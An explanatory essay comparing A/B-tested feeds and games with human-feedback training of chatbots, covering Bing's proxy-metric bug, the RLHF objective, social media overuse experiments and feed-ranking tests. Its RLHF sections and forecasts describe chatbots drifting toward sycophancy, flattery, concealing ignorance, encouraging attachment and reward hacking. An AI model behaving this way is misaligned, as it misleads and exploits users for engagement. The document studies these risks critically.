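# What heavily A/B-tested consumer products reveal about where preference learning converges

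## Background: A/B tests, human-feedback training and the forecast that links them

Preference learning means adjusting a system based on what people choose. Two industries do it on a large scale. Companies that run social media feeds, games and companion apps (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) show different versions of a product to different users and keep the version that gets the better response. Companies that build general chatbots such as ChatGPT train them on human judgments of their answers, and some also run live experiments before a launch. Feeds and games have gone through years more preference learning than general chatbots. If their history shows where preference learning tends to lead, it might help forecast how general chatbots will develop. Whether that forecast is reliable depends on how similar the two processes are, and it is easy to overstate the similarity.

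### How a company uses A/B tests

An A/B test is a live experiment in which a company randomly splits its users into two groups. One group keeps the existing product and the other gets a version with something changed. Each user stays in the same group from visit to visit. Software logs what users do, and after a week or two analysts compare the groups' averages. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. With millions of users, analysts can detect differences of a fraction of a percent.

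The number that analysts compare is often engagement, meaning any measured use of the product (clicks, watch time, messages sent, days active), or retention, the share of users who come back after a set period. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu want a number that a team can measure quickly and that still predicts the company's long-term goals, and they say that finding one is the hard part.

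Each A/B test has little effect on a product's direction, so companies steer by running thousands of them and launching the winners. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, runs more than 10,000 a year. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and in heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google the success rate on some metrics is 10 to 20%. A typical gain is between 0.1% and 2%. Bing has a relevance team of several hundred people whose job is to raise one metric by 2% a year. The team adds up the measured effects of all the changes it ships, and credits a change only after a repeat experiment. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare the process to climbing a hill, with the chosen metric as the height.

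Selecting changes by experiment moves a product toward whatever works on users, even if nobody chose that outcome in advance or understands how the product gets there. In 2012 a Bing employee proposed lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the ad's text. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months because nobody thought much of it. Then a developer tried it, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

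### The Bing bug and proxy metrics

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people who don't find what they want search again, and ads look relatively good next to bad results. Bing's executives tracked their progress by share of all searches and by revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a large success.

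A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The number of queries is usually a reasonable proxy for how useful people find a search engine, but it failed here because making search worse can also raise it. Kohavi and colleagues broke monthly queries down into the number of users, multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users. Bing wants sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people return, but it mostly wants queries per session to fall, provided people are finishing what they came to do and not giving up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion instead of total queries. Companies also set guardrail metrics, which are figures that a change must not make worse.

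This bug was easy to notice, but a change that made results slightly worse and raised queries by 1% would have looked like one of the many small successes that add up to a good year. Sessions per user is still a proxy, too. It treats coming back as a sign of satisfaction, which is reasonable for a search engine whose users can easily switch to a competitor, but less obviously so for a game or a feed.

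### Choices as evidence of what people want

Economists have long inferred people's satisfaction from their behaviour. Paul Samuelson formalised this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938, setting aside what consumers feel and looking only at what they buy. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent buyer will not then choose the second while the first is still affordable. The rival approach, stated preference, relies on what people say they want, in a survey for instance. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms assume revealed preference almost everywhere, including when they interpret A/B tests. They argue that even a platform run solely for its users' happiness would go wrong if users' choices differed from their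 wishes, as experiments on social media use suggest they often do. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training chatbots with human feedback, traces this objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who insisted in 1973 that choice and preference are different things.

Chatbot training can draw on both stated and revealed preferences. A paid rater who picks the better of two answers is making a choice, but only because someone asked, and the rater does not have to live with the result. That choice is therefore close to a stated preference. Sending another message is ordinary user behavior, so it is closer to a revealed preference.

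### Training a chatbot on human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (called RLHF Book online). RLHF starts with a language model that can continue text and that the developer has already tuned on sample questions and answers so that it replies like an assistant.

Next, people compare answers by looking at two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. Paid raters do much of this work, but ordinary users also contribute. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers side by side, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Feedback recorded from ordinary users in a live product is a user signal, and it doesn't have to involve deliberate judgment. Lambert mentions regenerating an answer, closing the tab and typing an angry message as signals that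 developers could use.

The developer has to turn these picks into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each answer a score r and makes the probability of a pick depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, people pick each about half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they pick A about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages.

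No one can rate every answer a chatbot might give, so the developer trains a reward model to predict the ratings. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for answers people chose relative to those they rejected, by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. According to the RLHF Book, this step used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern. The data are noisy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two projects in which people making such judgments disagreed 23% and 37% of the time.

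Last, the developer trains the chatbot itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this would push the chatbot toward odd text on which the reward model's scores mean little, so the developer subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

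KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the price of movement: a large β keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The best possible solution has a simple form:

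π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting model's probability for that answer, and π* is its probability after ideal training, which real training only approximates. The formula multiplies the old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a kind of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward serving as evidence.

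### How a slight bias becomes a large one

Human-feedback training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model, one that no rater asked for. Suppose a prompt allows a flattering answer and a plain one, raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time, and the starting model flatters 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bradley–Terry, the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Ideal training multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.20/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4, and the trained model flatters about 45% of the time. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 55, and it flatters about 86% of the time.

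The factor can be written as (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), so a smaller β amplifies the same preference for flattery more. At β = 0.1, training shifts the odds of flattery as much as ten independent pieces of evidence would, each favouring it by 55 to 45. At β = 0.05, the shift is equivalent to twenty such pieces. At β = 1, it is equivalent to one, and flattery rises from 10% to 12%.

Here, "converges" means approaching the one distribution that ideal training leads to for a given reward model, starting model and β. Further training at the same settings does not go past that distribution, but lowering β changes it. As β falls toward zero, the chatbot ends up giving only the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could produce. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer. With no KL penalty, the trained model gives that answer every time.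 The KL penalty can also produce near-total imbalances, which they call preference collapse, even with a perfect reward model. The standard objective has no term for matching the raters' proportions, so in the flattery example the trained model matches their 55% only by coincidence, at β ≈ 0.084.

A developer can also move a model far from its starting point through several small rounds of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, if each round takes the previous round's model as its new starting point, k rounds at β produce the same model as one round at β/k. Two rounds at 0.1, each of which looks restrained, therefore reach the same 86% as one round at 0.05. But in the paper's experiments, the two methods scored similarly on the reward model, while repeated resets did better on the true objective.

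Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition under which training increases sycophancy. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests; the paper formally defines it as agreement with a user's false belief. It increases when, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that agree carry a larger exponential weight on average than those that correct the user. Under light optimization, this happens if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy optimization, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreement scores worse on average. A starting model that almost never agrees with false beliefs gives training little to amplify, but this limits sycophancy only modestly. If the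 model in the example had flattered only 1% of the time at the start, it would finish at 7% with β = 0.1 and at 36% with β = 0.05.

Shapira and colleagues find the same pattern when a developer skips this last stage of training and instead draws several answers from the model, then sends the user the one with the highest score. If every flattering answer outscored every plain one, a model that flatters in 10% of its answers would give the user a flattering answer 81% of the time when 16 are drawn.

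### Over-optimization

The same arithmetic applies to a small preference for clear answers as to one for flattery, so it can't show whether the drift is harmful. Much of what makes chatbots pleasant to use came from amplifying small preferences like the one for clear answers. Over-optimization begins when raising the proxy score further no longer improves results on the actual goal, or worsens them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model reaches this point by exploiting a flaw in the metric. Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimized chatbot scores higher on reward even on new prompts, but the higher score no longer reflects progress on the actual goal.

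Researchers have seen this happen under controlled conditions. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, a team split its comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained a chatbot to score well on one model and used the other as a check. Both scores rose at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that such divergence follows regular curves. The shape of the curves depends on the optimization method, and their coefficients change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Both works measure a reward model against another standard of the same general type. Neither can detect a bias that all the raters share, because the check would share it too.

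### Two forecasts

One forecast is that human-feedback training will reproduce the traits of tuned feeds and games: compulsive use, flattery and emotional charge. In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, a position paper with no measurements of its own, Morgan and Ackerman (2026) note that social media and games came to hold people with well-timed rewards and praise. They argue that commercial chatbots are beginning to do the same through excessive affirmation, constant responsiveness and conversations that never quite finish. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar list by describing how testing could produce these traits. If a laboratory launches only the updates that do well on retention, its tests act as selection, much as they do at Bing. Real help improves retention but is hard to increase. It may be easier to agree with users, add follow-up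 questions, conceal ignorance and encourage attachment. The essay also concedes that each test supplies only one bit of information, whether or not to launch, and that such testing probably had not shaped chatbots much up to late 2025. A reward model has a far stronger effect because it scores every answer.

The other forecast, which is weaker and more general, is that training drifts toward whatever raises the measured signal most easily, and that this may differ from product to product. Lambert comes close to it in a lecture, offering the intuition that reinforcement learning always optimizes "the easiest objective to move". The Bing bug fits this general forecast but doesn't support the specific one, because bad search results are neither flattering nor exciting.

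"Cheaply" needs pinning down, or the general forecast will fit any outcome after the fact. The KL charge offers one definition. If a model gives a certain kind of answer a fraction p of the time, the charge for making it give that kind always, with no other change, is β × ln(1/p). For a habit already present in 10% of answers that comes to 2.3β. For something the model manages once in a thousand tries it is 6.9β. To see the effect, add a third kind of answer to the example, a really better one, which raters prefer to the plain answer 60% of the time but which the starting model finds only once in a thousand. The formula then gives these shares:

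| | Plain | Flattering | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.1 | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| β = 0.05 | 9% | 57% | 34% |
| β = 0.02 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The better answer has the higher reward throughout and eventually becomes the most common. Flattery leads early on because it was more common at the start. These numbers are invented, and it would be rash to conclude from them that developers should optimize harder, since errors in the reward model do the most damage under heavy optimization. But the table does suggest that a more capable starting model, which already gives good answers often, should drift less toward substitutes like flattery. That is a reason to doubt any forecast that simply extrapolates from feeds, because feeds choose among posts other people have written and cannot get better at writing them.

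The specific forecast would gain support if chatbots from different companies, trained on different signals, developed the same cluster of traits, and if those traits grew as training pressure rose. It would lose support if the traits depended on the signal, for example if ratings produced long, confident answers while message counts produced answers that urged users to keep chatting. It would also weaken if feeds and games did not share these traits, because chatbots would then have no common pattern to reproduce.

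The best evidence for the general forecast would be a case where someone predicted an easy way to raise the signal, the product then developed in that way, and its direction changed accordingly when the signal was changed. If a product were optimized hard for a long time on a flawed signal and showed no such drift, that would count against the forecast. This is hard to test on released chatbots because laboratories also place limits on training, and good behaviour may reflect those limits. Randomized comparisons are better evidence than before-and-after accounts. The most informative ones keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older or altered version for months or years, because a two-week test can record a rise in use and miss the users who leave later.

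## Social media use and self-control: when choices fail to show what people want

A/B tests record revealed preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts these with considered preferences, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider set of options and enough self-control. Economists have used real money to test two of these conditions for social media. One team measured self-control, and another asked students about an option they never normally have, in which everyone at their university quits together.

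### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. The researchers recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads that gave no hint of the subject. Participants installed an Android app that logged what was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which people initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total. Browsers accounted for 44 of those minutes, so calling the total "social media" use is slightly inaccurate.

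The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks, and told them about it three weeks in advance. While the bonus ran, these participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using less now makes people want less later.

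Separately, a random 60% of participants got a tool for setting their own daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people were choosing limits for their future selves. Depending on the version, someone who hit a limit could extend it immediately, extend it after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not extend it at all. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but more than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use. Over 12 weeks the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Someone whose choices in the moment matched their plans would have little reason to do that, because they could simply put the phone down.

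### From 22 minutes to 31%

The study's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from a model. No group in the experiment cut its use by 31% because of the limits.

In the model, people planning ahead value their use at some amount. When the moment comes, they choose as if every hour were worth γ dollars more, and γ measures temptation. Use also depends on a stock of habit s, which grows with use x and fades from one three-week period to the next:

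s_(t+1) = ρ(s_t + x_t)

The bonus shows how strongly people respond to price. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes a day for each dollar of hourly payment. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. The estimate of γ is the price that would have had the same effect, about $1.09 an hour.

The rate at which the bonus effect faded gives the strength of habit. An extra minute a day in one period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next, and what remains of the habit stock shrinks to 30% each period. If the extra minute is permanent, these contributions add up to 0.34/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes feed the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of removing temptation is

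24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of 153.

This calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, which is probably cautious, since many people extended their limits. It also assumes that demand is linear, that habits fade at a constant rate, that people ignore habit when they choose, and that what people choose in advance is what they really want. The most doubtful assumption is that habits respond to limits as they do to payments. If they did, the effect of the limits should have grown each week as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the tool. Still, the step from 24 minutes to 48 depends on a build-up that the limit group did not show, and without that step the figure is the measured 16%.

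Other features of the study could make the 31% estimate too high or too low. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be in an app store. But most alternative versions of the model give a higher figure, as does reweighting the sample to resemble American adults.

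The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that looks only at average watch time cannot tell these groups apart.

### A model of two selves

Allcott and colleagues measure overuse but leave out the company that runs the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe nothing except how long they stay.

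A user goes through a feed one item at a time. The impulsive self reacts first, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Only the reflective self's gains count as the user's utility. Four quantities matter:

- p, the "moreishness" of the feed: the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self
- q, its span: the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
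- v, the average value of an item while that interest lasts
- W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user wants to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps getting hooked, which takes another p/(1 − p) items and costs W each time. So:

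items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, and doesn't open the app at all if the second line is negative. With W set to 1, some invented feeds come out like this:

| Version of the feed | p | q | v | Items per visit | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
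| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Slow to deliver | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose the platform tests the original feed separately against the much more moreish feed and the feed that stays interesting for longer. Visits get 80% longer in both tests, but users' benefit falls by four-fifths with the more moreish feed and rises by 80% with the other. If the platform keeps adding moreishness, engagement will climb until users suddenly quit, and just before that point they will be getting nothing out of their visits.

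In the last row, users stay longer because the feed takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. Impulse plays no part. The Bing bug is another example. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement is strictly worse for users than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item.

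By the same reasoning, engagement is a reliable guide to utility when nothing on offer is very moreish and all items are worth about the same. Choosing the feed with the longest visits then gives users close to the most utility they could get. Engagement and utility can also rise together at first, before utility falls as engagement keeps rising. Suppose that moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8. Raising p from zero to about 0.55 lengthens visits from 5 items to 6.2 and raises utility from 5 to 6.5. Beyond that, utility falls, reaching zero when visits are 14.5 items long. A company that gradually raised p would have good evidence from its early years that engagement tracks satisfaction, but would be wrong to keep relying on that evidence.

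Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell which situation a platform is in. The platform can count how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because a feed that is hard to stop scrolling keeps some users longer while driving others away. It can suggest a break and count how many people leave at that point. Or it can ask users directly, as researchers did in a Twitter survey described in the next section. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which models how tempting an item is separately from its value to the user, also concludes that engagement is not a reliable guide to what users value.

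Counting visitors works in this model because anyone who would lose by visiting stays away, so users who keep coming back must be better off than they would be without the app. Bing's use of sessions per user relies on the same logic. The logic depends on W, the value of life off the platform, staying constant, but on a social network W depends on what everyone else is doing.

### When everyone else stays

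Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students in 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and giving it up for four weeks in exchange for a given sum. A computer then drew an offer, and students whose price was below it would receive that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The researchers repeated the exercise with different assumptions about what other students would do.

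| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | want $55 | want $47 |
| I leave after the other participating students were also asked to leave for pay | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participating students leave, including me | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the app by themselves but would have paid $24 to have everyone leave. Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Students who did not use the apps would have paid even more for this, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

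The two TikTok figures use different baselines. The $55 compares having TikTok with being the only person without it, while the $24 compares having it with nobody having it. They add up to $79, which on the paper's reasoning is what it costs a user to be left out. Users can be in this trap without lacking self-control. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out, while 11% and 33%, respectively, mentioned addiction.

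The result for TikTok is fairly strong. The one for Instagram is weak, since the median user put a positive value of $10 on everyone keeping it. The researchers ran the same procedure on navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether the odd wording of the last choice, or a dislike of big technology companies, had pushed students toward negative answers. The value of those apps stayed clearly positive. Selection is harder to rule out, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. The joint deactivation also never happened, because it required the researchers to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and they did not manage this anywhere. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of it at 45% on average, so they seem to have taken the offer seriously, but nobody has yet checked the $24 figure for TikTok against students' experience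 of a campus without it.

An ordinary A/B test cannot detect a trap like this, because it changes the app for some users while nearly everyone they know stays on it. It therefore measures the kind of value behind the $55 figure, not the $24 one. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. In an A/B test, that increase in demand would also look like a success.

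### The case for trusting choices

Defenders of revealed preference can point to the size of those payments, since people who want $55 to give up an app for a month presumably get something from it. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues estimates that all American social media users together lose about $20 billion a year from overuse. That looks small next to the estimates it cites of the benefits Americans get from a single platform, which range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The loss per person is $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants gave up for the limit tool.

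This defence mostly succeeds on self-control, because people can use an app too much and still be much better off for having it. But companies use A/B tests to decide whether to add a few more minutes of use, not whether an app should exist, and those are the minutes people value least. Participants gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour. An app's total value is therefore weak evidence of whether the next 1% of watch time is worth having. The estimates of large benefits also take everyone else's use as given, an assumption that Bursztyn and colleagues question.

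*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) offers another defence. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. A rational person knows this and weighs the future consequences before starting, so an addiction can be part of a consistent plan. On this view, the lasting effect of the bonus does not show that people made a mistake. Quitting abruptly does not show it either, since Becker and Murphy also derive "cold turkey" from their theory.

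The theory does imply that people should react to price changes before they happen. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that smokers cut down after a tax increase became law but before it took effect. With full foresight, phone users who knew that the bonus was coming would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, to make the later reduction easier. They cut it by only 2 minutes, or 12% of the prediction. When asked, they forecast the lasting effect of the bonus quite accurately, but they barely acted on that knowledge.

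Becker and Murphy can answer this, since they count even people who ignore the future entirely as rational, provided their preferences are stable. The demand for limits is harder for them to explain, because a consistent planner, however impatient, has no use for a device that blocks their own later choices. A sceptic might reply that only 5% of people in the initial sample already used a limiting app. Allcott and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the existing tools were too easy to override and that the wasted time may not be worth much to people. The last explanation would partly support revealed preference.

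The remaining defence of relying on choices is that surveys are worse, because people say what sounds good and have nothing at stake when they answer. In the collective-trap study's survey, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. When money was at stake and the question was about a month without the app on one campus, the figures were 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram. The two questions differ, and individual answers to them did correlate, but anyone relying on the survey alone would have picked Instagram as the bigger trap.

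This is a fair reason to distrust surveys, but it doesn't make engagement data more reliable, because the main evidence against engagement data comes from people's choices. People set themselves binding limits, turned down money to keep those limits, and chose to forgo payment so that everyone would leave. These choices conflict with the ones people make while scrolling. Someone who wants to learn from behaviour has to decide which choices to rely on, and the better candidates are those people make in advance with the relevant alternative in front of them.

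### What a single comparison can show

Moreishness has little effect on a rater who compares two chatbot answers. Unlike a scrolling user, the rater has to stop and pick, and no next item carries them along. A hurried rater may still go with a first impression. But the kind of overuse that Allcott and colleagues measured requires repeated use, and a one-off comparison doesn't reward an answer for producing it.

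For the same reason, the comparison doesn't measure the effects of repeated use. Researchers needed weeks of data to show that using a phone more now leads people to use it more later. A rater who enjoys a compliment can't report how the fiftieth one would feel, or whether they would come to depend on the chatbot for reassurance. They may also be unable to tell whether the answer is true.

A comparison also measures value only relative to the alternative offered. The same students valued TikTok at plus $55 or minus $24 depending on what they compared it with. A rater compares an answer only with the other answer on the screen, so under the Bradley–Terry model, the data look the same whether both answers are excellent or both are worse than no answer. Raters also can't express that they like being flattered but would rather chatbots didn't flatter everyone. Hiring more raters reduces the noise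 in the scores but doesn't supply this missing information.

The number of messages someone sends a chatbot is an ambiguous sign of what they want, much like the number of items they view in a feed. Nine messages could come from a user who is getting a lot done, one who can't stop, or one whose question the chatbot still hasn't answered. Quick reactions are no more reliable, since *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that signals collected in bulk over-represent fast, emotional responses. Training on comparisons is therefore likely to push a chatbot toward answers that please on a single reading, while training on message counts could push it toward answers that make the conversation hard to leave or don't quite finish the task.

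## Ranking experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

Social media companies have tested ranking posts by something other than engagement, and they kept some test groups going for years. Most of the results are private. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered many of the public ones in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a one-day workshop with outside researchers and staff from seven large platforms. Their evidence relies heavily on leaked Facebook documents and accounts by YouTube executives. It often lacks margins of error, and YouTube chose which of its results to discuss.

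### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens a feed, software gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely this person is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. Twitter's system predicted ten such actions in April 2023, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

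score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + w_share × P(share) + … + quality terms

The quality terms, such as a penalty for clickbait headlines, are the same for every user. A full system often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

The weights can decide which kind of post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a post that insults a politician and a 4% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult 0.08. If replies have a weight of 5 instead, the photo scores 0.15 and the insult 0.24. The insult ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than two likes.

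Companies use A/B tests to choose the weights, but the tests usually measure something other than the company's ultimate goal. A company may set a goal for daily users, judge its teams over 6 to 12 months against a holdout, decide on each launch after a test of one or two weeks, and rank individual posts by predicted clicks. "The platform maximizes engagement" could refer to any of these. Workshop participants had no agreed method for finding the weights that are best for long-term retention. Each combination needs a large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few. Ordinary usage logs are more plentiful, but they mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it. Participants tended to think that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, deserve more weight than quick ones if the aim is retention.

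### Ranked feeds against newest-first feeds

Ranking by predicted engagement raises use. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter has kept a control group on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that people in this group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

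These comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement prediction, because the ordinary feed's ranking also includes quality terms. Switching to a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some users may have left sooner because the posts were worse. The tests also changed only what participants saw, while their friends and the publishers they followed kept posting for a ranked feed.

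The extra time also doesn't show how much users benefit. If Allcott and colleagues are right that self-control problems cause about 31% of use, people would rather have spent some of that time on other things.

### Results that changed with the length of the test

Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer ranking terms for quality. The most important of these terms were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions (posts shown on screen) up about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than other users. In a normal launch test, removing the terms would have looked like a small success.

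YouTube made the opposite change and lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group.

A small, steady loss of users can produce such a reversal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dropping the filters makes each user 0.4% more active but makes an extra 0.05% of users quit every month. Activity is then up 0.35% after one month, back where it started after eight, and down 0.8% after two years. A two-week test could easily miss the extra losses. If each group has a million users, and 5% of them quit in any two weeks anyway, the group without filters loses about 250 more users than the other group, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 300. The Facebook evidence doesn't establish why activity fell or by how much.

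Longer tests sometimes favor engagement ranking. In an earlier Facebook experiment with a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down only 3% after 10 days but was still falling when the experiment ended. Stopping at that point would have led a company to underestimate how much ranking increases use. Users seem to need time to notice that a feed has got better or worse, so a short test can mislead in either direction. Seven-day chatbot tests, like those Meta ran on its AI characters, are shorter than all of these feed experiments.

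Two reversals are not many, and both favour the kind of quality filtering that the workshop's participants already believed in. Executives would be less inclined to talk about a filter that permanently drove users away. Still, the Facebook and YouTube results show that some unpleasant product features can come from measuring for too short a time. A company that cares only about keeping its users would have reason to remove clickbait if it measured for long enough, but it would still have no reason to remove features that harm people without driving them away.

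### YouTube's search for a better signal

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Misleading thumbnails are better at getting people to click on a video than at keeping them watching for ten minutes.

Watch time then became a company target. Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) covers the trial K.G.M. v. Meta, which concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. A lawyer questioned Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, about the goal of passing a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow maintained that the aim was value for viewers.

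In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), dated 25 March, the jury found that YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, and that YouTube knew or should have known of the danger to minors. Jurors also found Meta negligent. They awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes the judge as finding substantial evidence that Meta's design features caused the harm "regardless of the content". Meta appealed on 7 July, and Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, reported YouTube's appeal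 on 15 July. No ruling on either appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

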